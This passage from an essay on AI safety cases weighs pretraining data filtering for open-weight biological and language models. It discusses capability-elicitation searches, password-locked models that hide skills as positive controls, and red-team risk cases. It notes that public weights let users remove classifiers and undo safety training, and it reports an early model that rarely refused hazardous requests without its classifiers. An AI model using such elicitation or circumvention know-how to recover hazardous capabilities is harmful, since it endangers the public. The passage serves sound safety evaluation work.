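The best baseline for a filtered model is an unfiltered twin, trained the same way on the same data without the filter. The twin needs to go through the same search. For example, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed, and its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the twins shrank by only about a fifth.

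Both results belong in a safety case. The 63% matters for the claim that the capability is absent, because harm depends on what the model can do, not on how it compares with its twin. The comparison between twins shows how much of the filter's effect remained. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because pretraining is expensive, and a developer with a larger budget should repeat the runs.

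A failed search is little evidence that a filtered model lacks a skill unless the same search works on a model known to have it. Password-locked models are good positive controls. If a search loop can't unlock a hidden medical skill in one of them, its failure on the filtered model is no evidence that the skill is absent. Developers could also pretrain small copies of the filtered model with 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the medical text put back, then see at which amount the search starts to succeed. That would show reviewers how much medical text the filter could leave in without the test detecting it. Chemists check their instruments in a similar way, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the instrument detects it.

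Tests should include free-response questions as well as multiple choice, since O'Brien and colleagues' activation search raised scores on one format but not on the stricter one. Someone should also read a sample of the successes, as Qu recommends, to estimate how many correct final answers rest on bad reasoning.

Testing component skills can make the absence claim more convincing. A model that fails at diagnosis might be missing a dozen skills or only one. If it can already take a history, interpret the chemistry and weigh the probabilities, an attacker may only have to supply a short list of drug names. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing component tasks and easier versions of the full task to show a "margin of safety", the gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. Qu adds that researchers should record their predictions before any further training begins. If a model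 then solves the full task but fails tests of its supposed parts, Qu first suspects a fault in the tests or the list of skills.

The developer shouldn't be the only one to run these tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also commission a "risk case", in which another team argues that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues report that critics fault safety cases in general for giving false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work. A team with a fixed budget and a reward for restoring the capability would test the recovery claim more rigorously than a reader of the developer's report could.

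Finally, the results go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until the system is retired. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to watch public leaderboards for better ways of using models and to write down in advance how they will revise the case. For a filtered model, the obvious times to retest are when a new search method appears, a dataset leaks or coding agents clearly improve. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the AI Security Institute expects agents to get better at recreating biological tools from partial information, which could undermine safeguards that depend on withholding information. A developer that has released open weights can't recall them after a bad retest, but it can still use the result in planning the next release.

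### How much weight filtering can bear

Some people treat filtering as a main reason to publish a model's weights. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the *Deep Ignorance* study, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", and called filtering a powerful tool for balancing safety and innovation in open AI. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) mentions that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open releases.

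The best argument for this position is that open models have few other defences. GovAI's August 2026 survey covers five safeguards: data filtering and post-training in the model, monitoring and access control around it, and evaluations before release. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without monitoring or access control and can undo most post-training with little effort. Evaluations inform the decision to release the model but don't protect it afterwards. That leaves filtering as the only one of the five that still hinders an attacker.

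Others want filtering to be one layer among several. *Deep Ignorance* takes this view, and its results don't quite support Casper's wording, because the filtered models did learn from retraining, though slowly and incompletely. O'Brien and colleagues call data curation a "promising layer of defense" and conclude that other layers are needed because their models can use documents in the prompt. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* is more sceptical. It reports that a simple linear classifier could sometimes extract worrying information from filtered biological models without retraining them, and it questions filtering as a standalone procedure. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the removed data.

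Companies that keep their weights closed largely rely on layered safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does limited damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out defences for each stage of a model's life: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Its summary of the company's defences lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, but not data filtering.

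SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the extra layers help. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused a set of requests it should have refused. Versions with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If the weights had been public, users could have run the model without the classifiers, and nobody could have replaced the faulty copies.

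The two positions mostly concern different kinds of release, so they disagree less than they seem to. For a closed service, filtering is an optional extra. It makes the model somewhat less useful in neighbouring subjects, and changing a filter means pretraining again, while a developer can update a classifier in days. For open weights, whether filtering is enough by itself depends on the subject. It could be the main support for the safety case of a language model trained without hazardous biology, as long as good retraining text stays expensive and no comparable unfiltered model is public. If such a model is already public, the safety case depends on the uplift claim and the filter adds little. Filtering can't be the main support for a protein model's safety case, because the missing sequences are public and cheap to retrain on.

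A filter that is enough today may not remain enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail as systems become more capable, and Clymer and colleagues think that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. A developer who relies on a filter to justify publishing weights should therefore expect the safety case to stop holding at some point, and should decide before publishing whether the release would still be acceptable then.
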